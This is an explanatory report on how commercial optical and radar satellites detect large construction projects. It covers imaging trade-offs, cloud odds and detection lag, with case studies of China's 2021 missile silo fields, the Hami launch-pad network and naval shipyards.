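# Detecting rapid factory, shipyard and missile silo construction with commercial satellites

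## How commercial satellites see construction

Commercial imaging satellites photograph the ground, or scan it with radar, for paying customers. *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the Polar Geospatial Center at the University of Minnesota, lists IKONOS, launched in 1999, as the first satellite to offer the public sharp images, with a resolution of about 1 m. Arms-control researchers, think tanks and newspapers now use such images to follow building projects that governments do not announce, including missile silos, shipyards, weapons factories and data centres.

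Their findings bear on an old question in arms control, whether a state can build on a large scale without outsiders noticing. The question has gained urgency because some writers on AI expect AI-run factories and robots to build more of both, so that a country's industrial output might double in much less time than it does today. A state that hid the early part of such growth could gain a large lead before its rivals responded.

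How useful a satellite is for detecting construction depends on its resolution, footprint and revisit rate. *Resolution* is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so at 3 m resolution each pixel covers a 3 m by 3 m square. The *footprint* is the area of ground in one image. The *revisit rate* is how often a satellite, or a group of satellites, can image the same place.

### Wide images and sharp images

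A satellite's camera has a fixed number of pixels, and the satellite can send only a limited amount of data to the ground, so finer pixels mean a smaller footprint. Covering the same area with pixels one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many. China covers about 9.6 million km², so one complete image of it takes roughly 1 trillion pixels at 3 m and 100 trillion at 30 cm.

Operators publish the specifications of their satellites. *Facts and figures*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), covers Sentinel-2, a pair of camera satellites, and *Sentinel-1 Mission Status* (Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the Sentinel-1 radar pair. Images from both pairs are free. The US company Planet documents its large fleet of small satellites, the Doves, and its *Pelican Delivers the Details* presents a newer type that takes sharper images. Other sellers of sharp photographs include Airbus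 (*Optical Satellite Imagery*, 2024), BlackSky (*Gen-3 constellation*, 2025) and the US company Vantor, which traded as Maxar until 2025. The Finnish company ICEYE sells radar images. Its *Imaging Modes* lists the sizes on offer, and ICEYE (2022) explains their uses.

| Satellites | Finest resolution | Size of one image | Revisit rate, as stated | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (camera) | 10 m | strip 290 km wide | 5 days at the equator | ESA |
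| Sentinel-1 (radar) | 5 × 20 m in its wide mode | strip 250 km wide | 6 days | Miranda and colleagues |
| Planet Doves | 3 m | 32.5 × 19.6 km | almost daily | Planet |
| Planet Pelican | 50 cm | strip 8 km wide | several times a day | Planet |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo | 30 cm | strip 14 km wide | daily | Airbus |
| Vantor WorldView Legion | 34 cm | strip 10 km wide | up to 15 times a day (whole Vantor fleet) | PGC, Vantor |
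| BlackSky Gen-3 | 35 cm | from 3.7 × 4.9 km | hourly, with all 16 satellites | BlackSky |
| ICEYE (radar) | 25 cm to 15 m | 5 × 5 km to 100 × 100 km | up to several times a day | ICEYE, ICEYE |

Sellers quote their best figures, some of which need qualifying. The Doves' 3 m is the pixel size of the finished product, but ESA's *About PlanetScope and SkySat* gives the native resolution as 3.7 to 4.0 m. The figures near 30 cm apply to a black-and-white band; the colour pixels of Pléiades Neo and Legion are 1.2 m and 1.36 m wide. BlackSky's hourly revisit assumes a full fleet, and in March 2026 the company still described its Gen-3 monitoring as daily.

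A fleet that can revisit one place often may still be slow to cover a whole country. Vantor can collect about 3.5 million km² a day at 30 cm, so its entire fleet would need almost three days to cover China once, if it did nothing else. The Doves can collect 350 million km² a day, a hundred times as much, according to ESA's *PlanetScope*. That is over twice the Earth's land area, so the figure presumably counts overlaps. The Doves image whatever passes beneath them without waiting for orders, while the sharp satellites mostly point where customers ask, so a place that nobody suspects may go a long time without a sharp image.

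Three Dove images can cover 1,800 km², about the size of one of the missile silo fields that researchers found in China in 2021. The same area takes about 100 of BlackSky's smallest scenes. *China's Nuclear Missile Silos, Flash Floods in the Himalayas* (Kimball, 2021) quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, as saying that the discovery would have been impossible without the Doves because high-resolution images have such small footprints. Kimball was writing for Planet, which operates the Doves and has an interest in the claim, but the image counts support it.

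Analysts therefore tend to work in two steps. In a *broad-area search*, they look for unknown sites across a whole region in wide, coarse images. In *known-site monitoring*, they order narrow, sharp images of a suspicious spot, and may keep ordering them for years. ICEYE sells images for both steps from the same satellites. Its finest mode covers 25 km² at 25 cm resolution, and its "Strip" mode covers 1,500 km² at 3 m. The company recommends Strip for detecting changes over vast areas and its "Spot" mode, with scenes as small as 5 by 5 km, for identifying objects.

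The gap between the two kinds of image may narrow. Planet's *Our Constellations* announces Owl, a successor to the Doves meant to take near-daily images in the 1 m class. If Owl performs as planned, each building will cover about nine times as many pixels in a search image as it does now.

### Detecting, identifying and knowing the purpose

Analysts detect new construction by comparing images of the same place taken on different dates, a method called *change detection*. Identifying an object means determining what kind it is, such as telling a factory hall from a greenhouse or a lorry from a bus. Determining what a factory will make is harder still.

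No fixed number of pixels separates noticing an object from classifying it, because contrast, shadow and viewing angle also matter. A factory hall of 200 m by 100 m covers 200 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, about 2,200 in a Dove image and over 200,000 in an image with 30 cm pixels. Even 200 pixels are enough to notice a bright new rectangle on a former field. A lorry 10 m long and 2.5 m wide covers about three pixels by one in a Dove image and looks like a smudge. At 35 cm it covers about 29 by 7, or some 200 pixels, and a private car covers about 65. BlackSky's *Gen-3* (2025) lists software that sorts vehicles into cars, vans, buses, semi-trucks and construction vehicles at this resolution, so 65 pixels are apparently enough for a rough classification. The same data sheet marks military vehicle types and buildings as "coming soon".

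Analysts can often work out what a facility is for if it has a *signature*, a visible feature that distinguishes one kind of facility from others. Earth banks around widely spaced small buildings, for example, suggest that workers there handle explosives. Other plants have no signature. A hall that makes washing machines might look the same from above as one that makes drones, even at higher resolution. In such cases analysts need information from outside the image, such as a company register, a tender notice or a photograph from the ground.

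### Cloud

Cameras cannot see through cloud, so a pass over a site is useful only if it gives a *clear look*, a pass on which cloud does not hide the site. Suppose that a satellite passes once a day and that each pass has the same independent chance *p* of a clear look. The chance that all of *n* passes fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one clear look is therefore

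P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and 14 days, P is about 96%. The average wait for the first clear look is 1/*p*, or five days.

A *p* of 0.2 is reasonable for a moderately cloudy climate. According to eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*, the mission passes over every five days and aims for a cloud-free image of Europe and Africa every 15 to 30 days. That is one clear pass in every three to six, or a *p* between 0.17 and 0.33.

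The chance of a clear look on a single pass, *p*, varies widely across China. As an illustration, assume that *p* is 0.6 in the dry deserts of Gansu, in the north-west, and 0.1 in the often cloudy Sichuan Basin. Four daily passes then give a 97% chance of at least one clear look in the desert. In the basin, 14 daily passes give only 77%, and it takes four weeks to reach about 95%. Less frequent passes reduce the chance further. ESA's *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide* gives a revisit time of two to three days at middle latitudes, or about five to seven passes in a fortnight. With *p* = 0.2, that gives a 67% to 79% chance of a clear look.

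The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that cloud cover is independent from day to day, when a cloudy day makes another cloudy day more likely. If 20% of days are still clear in the long run, but a cloudy day follows a cloudy day with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, the chance of 14 cloudy days in a row is 0.8 × 0.9¹³, or about 20%. The chance of a clear view within a fortnight then falls from 96% to 80%, and it takes 28 days to reach 95%.

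A 200 m hall can be seen through a gap in the cloud, so even a mostly cloudy image may show it. Planet used to hold back images that its software could not match to the map, which it attributes to cloud in about 95% of cases. Since July 2023 it has published them, though with only an approximate location. Software can also combine several partly cloudy images into one clear one. *GRASP EARTH* (Hatakeyama, Kawakita and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that gathers Sentinel-2 images from two weeks before a chosen date to two weeks after it, deletes the cloudy pixels and takes the median of those that remain. The resulting image blends about four weeks, which makes it harder to date the start of work precisely.

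### What radar adds

Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes. This technique, called synthetic aperture radar (SAR), works at night and through cloud, so nearly every pass produces a usable image. In the Sichuan example, the Sentinel-1 pair would deliver its first usable image within six days, while an optical satellite that passes daily might need a month.

Radar echoes can also help reveal construction because, as Hatakeyama and colleagues explain, man-made structures generally return a stronger signal than vegetation, and water returns very little. Their tool compares Sentinel-1 images from two dates and colours the places where the echo has strengthened or weakened by more than a threshold. It can also plot the average echo strength over any area against time. They tested it on the Olympic village in Tokyo, where builders worked from 2017 to 2020. The echo over the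 site strengthened between September 2016 and March 2017, and they took this as the period in which construction began. This was a single test on a site where they already knew what had been built.

During the May 2021 drought in Taiwan, the same tool marked several reservoirs in the colour that had indicated new buildings in Tokyo, because dry mud returns more radar signal than water. Radar can show that a surface has changed, but someone still has to find out why.

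Free radar is too coarse for much more than that, since its 5 m by 20 m pixels cannot show a vehicle. Commercial radar is far sharper. Umbra's *Record-breaking resolution collected at the highest volumes* lists resolutions of 25 cm to 1 m over scenes of 5 by 5 km to 10 by 10 km, and Capella Space sells similar images. ICEYE (2025) advertises resolution of up to 16 cm from its newest satellites. The "400 km" in the same announcement is the width of the area where the satellite can aim, and a single sharp image covers only a small part of it. Defense Advancement's *New Scan Wide Imaging Mode Launched for Synthetic Aperture Radar* reports an ICEYE mode that covers 200 by 300 km at 27 m resolution.

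Even sharp radar images show no colour or painted markings, tall structures in them appear to lean towards the satellite, and a metal roof blocks radar pulses just as it blocks light. Transmitters on the ground can also spoil the images. Miranda and colleagues report that filtering has cut radio interference in Sentinel-1 data from 20% to under 1%, but that jamming persists over particular areas. The supply of free radar images fell when one of the first two Sentinel-1 satellites failed, leaving a single satellite with a 12-day cycle until a replacement arrived. ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) set 29 June 2026 as the date for the two newest satellites to take over as the working pair.

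### The stages of a building project

Construction takes time and looks different at each stage, which gives observers several chances to notice it. In *Smartflow*, McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) trained a computer model at BlackSky to trace "heavy construction" through a series of images from Sentinel-2, Planet and other satellites. Their definition includes large industrial and commercial buildings but not single-family homes, sports fields or roads. The model marked sites from land clearing onward, and the team stresses that distinguishing types of construction requires images from several dates. They gave examples from Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, but published no accuracy figures, so the work shows that the stages are visible but not how often software would miss them.

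Bulldozers first strip the vegetation and level the ground, turning a plot of 500 m by 400 m from green or brown to bare soil. Sentinel-2 records that plot in 2,000 pixels. This stage is the easiest to detect but the hardest to interpret, because a warehouse, a housing estate and a missile plant all begin as bare earth.

The foundations come next, with trenches, pits and concrete pads. A footing 2 or 3 m wide is smaller than one Dove pixel but spans seven to ten pixels in a 30 cm image. At this stage the building's layout is visible from above, including any unusually deep pit or thick slab.

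Once the frame goes up, its rows of steel or concrete columns give a strong radar echo, and their spacing shows how wide the clear floor inside will be. Analysts can also measure the building's height from its shadow. A wall of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h*/tan *s*, where *s* is the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, a hall 15 m high casts a shadow of 26 m, almost nine Dove pixels.

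Once the roof is on, a camera sees only a flat surface, and an analyst who has no sharp image of the earlier stages has lost the chance to see the floor plan. Some builders cover the site earlier with an *environmental shelter*, a temporary building or inflated dome that keeps off the weather and also blocks the view. The shelter itself remains visible, and an odd-looking dome in an empty landscape can attract attention.

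During fit-out, workers install machines indoors, where satellites cannot see them. Power lines and substations, cooling units, pipes, fences, rail spurs, and cars in the staff car park are still visible outside. These features are often better evidence of the site's purpose than the building itself, but they appear late, sometimes only when production is about to start.

### Detection lag

The cases in the following sections differ most in their *detection lag*, the time from the first ground works to the first public identification of what is being built. This includes the time it takes for a satellite to capture a clear image, for someone to examine it, for a sharper image to follow if needed, and for the building to become identifiable.

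Satellites account for little of the delay in detecting construction. A wide image of the cleared ground should exist within days or weeks, even under cloud. A sharper image can follow soon after, since BlackSky promises in its data sheet to take under 10 hours from order to collection and under 90 minutes from collection to delivery, weather permitting. A delay of many months suggests that nobody was examining the site, or that the building's purpose was not yet clear.

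Once analysts know where a site is, they can usually measure the lag between the start of construction and its public identification. Planet has imaged almost all land nearly every day since 2017, so they can search its archive for the first image showing bare earth. This lag is an upper limit on how long the project stayed hidden from other states, because intelligence agencies have their own satellites and may have found the site earlier without saying so.

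## China's missile silo fields, found in 2021

In the summer of 2021, researchers found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China, using satellite images that anyone could buy or download. A silo is a vertical shaft that holds a missile ready for launch. China then had about 20 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the new fields have room for about 320. China had not announced the work. The researchers explained how they found each field and later used archived images to date the first digging, so the delay between the start of construction and its discovery is known unusually well.

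### From a television film to a search clue

The discovery began when Hans Kristensen came across a short film of a military exercise on the Chinese state television channel CCTV-7. Kristensen works at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington that estimates the size of nuclear arsenals. He matched features in the film with satellite images, as his colleague Matt Korda recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), and found a large missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, that outside researchers had not identified before. The People's Liberation Army Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, trains its launch crews there.

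Kristensen's *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2019, described a new kind of silo at Jilantai. Workers had started building it in June 2018 and put a roof over it. They removed the roof in May 2019, which exposed the shaft to satellites. The silo was 5 to 6 m across, compared with 8 to 9 m for older Chinese silos, and lacked the large exhaust vents that protect liquid-fuelled missiles from the heat of launch. Kristensen thought it might be for a solid-fuel missile such as the DF-41, a new ICBM that he had also seen on lorries in the same area.

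By February 2021 he had counted 16 silos at Jilantai. Crews had started the 11 newest in late 2020. The earlier silos had stood under solid buildings while under construction, but each of the new ones seemed to have a tent or an inflated bubble over it.

Kristensen did this on a small budget, as he explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Google Earth's images of the area mostly dated from 2013 and 2014. His subscription to sharp images from Maxar cost too much for searching large areas, and Planet charged a high price even for coarse ones. He therefore looked for new structures in free Sentinel images and ordered sharp images only of the spots that had changed.

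He also wrote that a couple of new silo clusters might appear at existing missile bases once the Rocket Force had settled on a design. When he wrote this, 11 shelters were already standing in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province, where China had no known missile base. Crews were about to start work on more than a hundred further sites there.

### Three fields in six weeks

Decker Eveleth found the Yumen field as a college senior, according to the episode notes for *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion* (Eveleth and Panda, 2026). He had been working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute on a list of the Rocket Force's units and their bases. In Planet's images of north-western China, he saw a large number of shelters like those at Jilantai. The Washington Post broke the news on 30 June 2021 in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (Warrick, 2021), which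 reported 119 nearly identical construction sites.

In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 sites and gave their reasons for identifying them as silos. The shelters over the sites matched those at Jilantai, where parts of the silos had been visible outside the shelters. At some sites, images showed a round pit before the shelter went up. Each site was about 3 km from its nearest neighbours, and trenches, presumably for cables, connected each apparent launch control centre to ten sites.

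Korda then searched for domes in Xinjiang, the region west of Gansu. Near the city of Hami, about 380 km north-west of Yumen, he found a second field, which The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) made public on 26 July. Crews had put domes over 14 sites and cleared the soil at another 19. The rest was an outline on the ground, but its pattern was regular enough for him and Kristensen to estimate, in the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, that the finished field would have about 110 silos.

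On 12 August, Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, spotted a third field near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The War Zone reported the find the same day in *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. Bugos and Masterson (2021) report in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* that the field had at least 29 silos at that point, 13 of them under domes. Its layout differed from that of the first two fields. Korda now puts the total for all three fields at 320 silos. Subtracting 120 at Yumen and 110 at Hami leaves about 90 at Ordos, about three times the early count.

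### How long the work went unnoticed

The table compares the date work started at each site with the date researchers first publicly identified it. The start dates come from the researchers' later searches of the archives and are not exact. For Hami, *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (Kristensen and Korda, 2021) gave February 2021, a few weeks earlier than the start date in Kristensen and Korda's July report.

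| Site | Work began | Public identification | Detection lag | Silos counted then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jilantai, first silo of the new type | June 2018 | September 2019 | 15 months | 1 |
| Jilantai, 11 more | late 2020 | February 2021 | 2 to 4 months | 11 |
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | about 15 months | 119 or 120 |
| Hami | early March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | almost 5 months | 33 started, about 110 expected |
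| Ordos | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 3 to 4 months | 29 |

The 15-month lag at Yumen covers two phases of construction. Between March and October 2020, workers put up 11 solid shelters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. Most of the building came after February 2021, when crews put up inflated domes across the rest of the field. Lewis and Eveleth at first told reporters that work had begun after February 2021, but corrected this when they found earlier construction in older images. Counted from February 2021, the lag at Yumen was four to five months, the same as at Hami.

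Nobody noticed the 11 solid shelters, although they were large enough to show up in satellite images. Similar shelters at other Chinese sites measured about 32 by 66 m, or some 235 pixels in a Dove image. Specialists already knew the design. The Federation of American Scientists lists earlier sightings of such buildings over a silo at the Wuzhai test site, over the first silos at Jilantai and over old launch sites at Sundian. Eveleth had helped to document the Sundian shelters in 2020. But a shed with a pitched roof looks like a warehouse, and the 11 were spread over some 1,800 km², about one for every 165 km², in a place where nobody outside government was looking for missiles.

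The lags at Hami and Ordos are shorter partly because construction there began a year later than at Yumen. All three fields came to light within six weeks because one find set off a search for more. If work at Hami had also begun in March 2020, Korda would probably still have found the field in July 2021, after 16 months. The lags of three to five months show how fast a handful of motivated people could find a second and a third field once they knew what to look for, but they are a poor guide to how long an unfamiliar kind of project would stay unnoticed.

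The pattern was the same at Jilantai, on a smaller scale. The first silo of the new type there took 15 months to become public, mostly because a roof covered it. The next 11 took a few months, because by then Kristensen was checking the area regularly.

### What a search image had to show

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the standard dome at Yumen covered 4,125 m². That is about 460 pixels in a Dove image at 3 m resolution and 41 in a Sentinel-2 image at 10 m. Either is enough to notice a dome, but an analyst still has to find it in the image. Neighbouring domes 3 km apart are 1,000 pixels apart in a Dove image, which at full zoom is more than half the width of many computer screens. If all 120 sites had carried a dome at once, the domes would have covered about half a square kilometre, less than 0.03% of the field as Lewis and Eveleth measured it.

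According to Lewis and Eveleth, a sharp image covers 30 square miles (78 km²), and the Yumen field covers about 700 square miles (1,800 km²). An analyst who already knew where the field was would need at least 24 sharp images to cover it once. Covering all of China would take over 120,000 sharp images, compared with about 15,000 Dove images.

The sources disagree about the size of the field. The Federation of American Scientists gives about 800 km² each for Yumen and Hami, and Bugos and Masterson give about 300 square miles (780 km²) each. Geometry favours the lower figure for Hami, since a block of 10 by 11 silos spaced 3 km apart measures 27 by 30 km, or 810 km². A compact block of 120 silos would take up about 900 km². But Warrick described the Yumen sites as lying in two huge swaths, so the figure of 700 square miles (1,800 km²) probably includes empty ground between or around them. If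 the smaller area is right, 11 sharp images would cover the field.

The Doves may have been indispensable for describing the field, as Lewis claims, since near-daily images let him and Eveleth follow progress at each site. His claim seems too strong for detection, because Lee found the Ordos field in free Sentinel-2 images. Each dome covered 41 pixels or slightly more, since the round domes there were larger. Lee already knew about the domes, however, and it is hard to say whether anyone would have recognised the first field at 10 m resolution.

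### Why the domes gave the silos away

The domes partly served to protect construction from the weather. Winter temperatures around Jilantai can fall below −25 °C, at which fresh concrete may freeze and crack, and sandstorms cross much of the region. Crews can pour concrete all year inside a dome with controlled air. The domes also hide the shaft from cameras. China's silos of the 1970s and 1980s were also covered, and declassified American reports mention large rectangular covers and camouflage nets, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

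The inflated covers at Yumen hid the details of each silo but made the field as a whole easier to find. An inflated dome in a city looks like an indoor tennis court, but identical domes 3 km apart in an empty desert have few ordinary explanations. The Federation's researchers knew of no other group of inflated domes on this scale anywhere in China. Because the covers were uniform, analysts could also count the silos without seeing them. The same model of dome stood at a Rocket Force training area, so analysts could work out who was building at Yumen and for what purpose, which might have taken longer from images of bare holes.

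Satellites also photographed some sites before the shelters went up and after they came down. Crews usually clear the ground, erect the shelter and then dig, but sometimes they dig first. At one silo in Jilantai, images from early August 2019 show a deep hole 6 m wide inside a shallower pit of 14 to 15 m, a month before the shelter covered it. By the end of 2021 workers had removed more than 40 shelters across the sites, at least 29 of them at Yumen. The uncovered sites had what looked like hatches on raised mounds, small auxiliary buildings and access roads with wide turns for long lorries.

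In July 2021 the radar company Capella Space imaged a dome that was still standing at Yumen. The dome's fabric, unlike a metal roof, let some of the radar pulses through, so analysts could make out the frame of the vehicle airlock, the outlines of some structures and signs of activity in the middle, where they expected the shaft to be. The Federation of American Scientists cautioned that little else was clear. The image was consistent with a silo but was not enough to confirm one.

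### Roads and wind turbines

Free radar images showed traces of the Yumen project long before Eveleth found it. SpaceNews (2021) reported that James Lewis (not Jeffrey Lewis), an imagery analyst at the defence company L3Harris, checked the published location in Sentinel-1 images from July 2020 to July 2021. Dark lines appeared one after another, which he interpreted as new roads between the silo sites. He also found groups of man-made objects, which he identified on Google Earth as wind turbines. He said that the vehicle tracks would have been very hard to see in ordinary photographs.

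Radar is well suited to finding such tracks. Korda describes coherent change detection, in which analysts overlay several radar images taken from the same flight path and calculate the small differences between them. This can reveal that heavy vehicles have disturbed a dirt road that looks unchanged in a photograph.

James Lewis showed that the roads were detectable in free data while the project was still unknown, but people who saw them might not have understood their purpose, because new roads in a desert can also lead to a mine or a wind farm. The purpose of the turbines is also uncertain. Lewis took them to be the silos' power supply because few people live nearby. However, wind farms often stand far from the people who use their electricity, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that some American silos also have wind turbines close by, without suggesting that they power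 the silos. Lewis also believed that there were more than 119 silos but declined to say how many.

Some commentators, including Chinese media, said that the supposed silos were a wind farm. The idea was reasonable for a coarse image, since both wind farms and silo fields have regularly spaced pads joined by roads. The Federation's researchers checked a site elsewhere in China with a similar pattern and found that it was a wind farm. Its pads were much closer together than the 3 km at Yumen, and sharper images showed small structures quite unlike a dome. Counting every regular pattern in a 10 m image as a silo field would therefore misidentify some wind farms. US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, also rejected the wind-farm explanation for Yumen and Hami, according to The War Zone.

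### What US officials already knew

American officials knew something about China's silo construction before the public did. On 20 April 2021, ten weeks before the news about Yumen, the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Charles Richard, gave the Senate a written statement. *China close to 'any plausible nuclear strategy', says USSTRATCOM chief* (Dominguez) reports that it listed solid-fuel ICBM silos "on a potentially large scale" among China's advances. According to the hearing transcript (U.S. Strategic Command, 2021), he told senators that China's expansion had sped up within the past year and that it was moving to silo-based solid-fuel missiles. He did not say where the silos were or how many China was building. The senators then went to a classified briefing.

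His words do not prove that he knew about Yumen, since Kristensen had published the 16 silos at Jilantai two months earlier. But 16 silos in a training area seem too few to describe as large scale. The New York Times thought American spy satellites had probably detected the new construction months before. When the Hami field became public, Strategic Command tweeted that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). China's foreign ministry told reporters it was not aware of the situation.

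Washington may therefore have known of the Yumen field for much of the 15 months. No public document shows whether intelligence agencies recognised the first sheds in 2020 or understood them only when the domes spread. The Pentagon did not publish its own images. At a conference on 12 August 2021, Richard joked that he usually had to pay people to do such work and urged the amateurs to keep looking. The following March, in *Statement of Charles A. Richard*, Richard (2022) credited commercial images with revealing the three fields and said each had about 120 silos.

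Outside specialists had doubted some of the Pentagon's earlier warnings about Chinese nuclear growth, and officials had offered little evidence that others could check. After June 2021, critics could examine pictures and coordinates themselves. The War Zone noted that the silo fields seemed to have convinced some skeptics.

### Full silos or empty ones

The number of silos is a poor guide to the number of missiles. Jeffrey Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China was planning a "shell game", in which it would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them. Eveleth was neutral. In support of the idea, Lewis and Eveleth point to an American plan of the late 1970s to spread 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile, in a layout much like the one at Yumen. At that ratio, 120 silos would hold about five missiles. In the 1980s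 China studied the American scheme and then dug shallow holes to look like silos.

Kristensen and Korda accepted that a shell game was possible but asked why China would build several fields if one would do. Their objection is reasonable but not decisive, because an attacker would need more warheads for every extra silo, whether or not it holds a missile. The images are evidence against shallow fakes, the cheapest kind of decoy. Several show curved sections that look like pieces of a silo wall, which a shallow fake would not need, but the images cannot rule out real silos that stay empty.

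China may also have meant the silos to be seen. The New York Times's reporters thought they were clearly built to be discovered, perhaps as something to trade away in arms talks. A shell game would also require a rival to see the silos but not know which ones held missiles. If China did want them seen, it made little effort to hide the fields' locations and used the covers only to hide details. In that case, Eveleth and Korda succeeded against light concealment, and they were also looking for a repeated, distinctive object in open desert.

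In 2023 Strategic Command told Congress that China had more ICBM launchers than the United States. That count, which had a cut-off of October 2022, seemed to include hundreds of silos that did not yet have missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States*. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded about 100 ICBMs across the three fields, just under a third of the 320 silos. That is far more missiles than the MX scheme would have put there, but far fewer than the silos could hold. China might still be filling the silos, or it might leave most of them empty.

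Commercial images have not shown how many of the silos hold missiles, because a closed hatch looks the same whether or not there is a missile beneath it. Loading is visible if a satellite passes at the right moment, and a Maxar image from the summer of 2021 showed what appeared to be a loading operation at Jilantai. To count missiles this way, analysts would need a sharp image of each of the 320 silos while a crew was loading it, and crews could wait for cloud or darkness.

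### The launch pads near Hami

After July 2021 the Hami field was among the best-known military sites in China, and the Federation of American Scientists kept a public map of its progress. Researchers also noticed other unexplained construction there, including tunnels in the nearby mountains, but a much larger complex to the south-west went largely unreported until May 2026, when Reuters published *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026). The investigation described more than 80 pads, along with bunkers and communications sites, spread over thousands of square kilometres of desert. The Telegraph India published the full text as *China builds launch pad network near nuclear missile silos, satellite images show*.

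Two octagon-shaped bases, about 140 km and 230 km from the Hami silos, are at the centre of the network. China built them over the past six years, with housing, armoured bunkers, fortified weapons stores, airfields and railheads. Dirt roads and buried conduits, which may hold fibre-optic cables, run from each octagon to concrete pads among rocky outcrops and dry creek beds. Images from April and May 2026 show exercises with large military vehicles around the northern octagon. In places, they also show what two analysts interpreted as camouflaged launch sites cut into the ground.

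Six years is the longest the detection lag could be for the network as a whole, and the true figure may be much shorter, so it is not directly comparable with the 15 months at Yumen. Other observers had already documented the octagons, and Reuters claimed to be first only in reporting the extent of the pads, the recent exercises and what analysts thought the pads were for. It did not date the first pad.

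Even so, this large project took much longer to become public than Yumen, though both began in about the same year. A pad is a patch of concrete with no dome over it and no regular grid around it, and these pads were a long way from where people were looking. A circle with a radius of 230 km around the silo field covers about 166,000 km², or more than 2,000 sharp images of the size that Lewis and Eveleth described. Analysts who searched for domes, as Korda did, would have passed over the pads even in images that contained them. In late 2021 the Federation of American Scientists warned against confirmation bias and noted that there might be relevant sites that nobody had spotted.

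The purpose of the complex is still uncertain. Three scholars told Reuters that the pads could serve air-defence missiles or electronic warfare units, and that the larger ones could serve lorries carrying ICBMs. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment saw a real possibility that the octagons help to command the nuclear forces at Hami. Their shape is not enough to identify their purpose, since a third octagon, south of the Lop Nur nuclear test site, appears to be a target range with mock-ups of Western fighter jets.

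Analysts face the same problem at Jilantai, the site they have watched longest. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* describes a fixed launcher there that seems able to fire several missiles and looks too shallow for an ICBM. The institute could not determine its type from satellite images.

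## China's naval shipyards

Shipyards are far easier to find than silos. They need deep water, tall cranes and docks hundreds of metres long, and outsiders have known the location of China's main naval yards for decades. Analysts can therefore skip the broad-area search and use satellite images to estimate how many warships a yard could build in a year and count how many it has built.

The state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the world's largest shipbuilder, owns the country's main naval yards. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, have published a series of studies of the yards using satellite images.

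### A new yard on Changxing Island

Between 2005 and 2008, the state shipbuilder CSSC moved its Jiangnan yard from central Shanghai to Changxing Island, in the Yangtze. It enlarged the yard by nearly a third between 2016 and 2020. Jiangnan built the *Fujian*, China's third aircraft carrier, and many of the navy's destroyers. *Changxing Island* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2023) follows the construction of a second yard beside Jiangnan for Hudong-Zhonghua, which builds amphibious assault ships and frigates.

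CSSC broke ground on the shipyard on 4 January 2021, and workers reportedly poured the floor of a new dry dock in October 2022. Satellite images from January 2023 showed earth still filling most of the planned basin for fitting out ships. By 23 April, water covered almost all of the basin and the dock had taken shape, measuring about 650 m by 94 m. The cost of about $2.6 billion and the planned area of 4.3 km² were public, so the images were mainly useful for checking progress against the plan.

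According to Naval News' *Chinese Navy Growth*, the new site would add about 50% to the shipbuilding area. CSIS gives a similar figure, 58% of Jiangnan's existing area. Measuring only the new site would overstate the growth in China's total capacity, because Hudong-Zhonghua is moving to the island and its old yard in the city will become a waterfront attraction.

The images also did not show who would use the site. Naval News first took it for an extension of Jiangnan and later corrected the article. Naval News suggested that China might want the space for nuclear-powered carriers, or that export orders were interfering with naval work at Hudong-Zhonghua's old yard.

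Sharp satellite images show how far work has progressed on ships in the basins. On 23 April 2023 a destroyer at Jiangnan had no hatches over its missile launchers, so analysts could see the launch cells. Shelters still covered the *Fujian*'s three catapults, but a ship that houses workers during tests had arrived beside the carrier, and the CSIS team expected sea trials within months. Workers had removed the shelters by 17 October, but the same researchers were still expecting the trials six months later (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues 2023, *Tracking China's Naval Modernization at Key Shipyards*). The support ship's arrival showed that sea trials were next but was a poor guide to when they would start.

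### From docks and halls to output

A yard's yearly output is the number of hulls it can assemble at once divided by the number of years each hull stays in place. A dock with room for two hulls that each stay two years launches one ship a year. If each stays six months, the dock launches four.

One image is often enough to estimate how many hulls a yard can build at once. The new dock on Changxing, for example, is just long enough for two ships of the *Fujian*'s length (316 m) end to end. Measuring how long hulls stay in a dock takes a series of images. Yards shorten that time by building large sections elsewhere and lifting them into place, so analysts also look at cranes and at hull sections lying in the open. The more a crane can lift, the larger the sections can be and the less work remains in the dock. At Jiangnan in October 2023, Funaiole and colleagues spotted a large piece of superstructure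 on the ground that a floating crane would later lift onto an unfinished satellite-tracking ship nearby.

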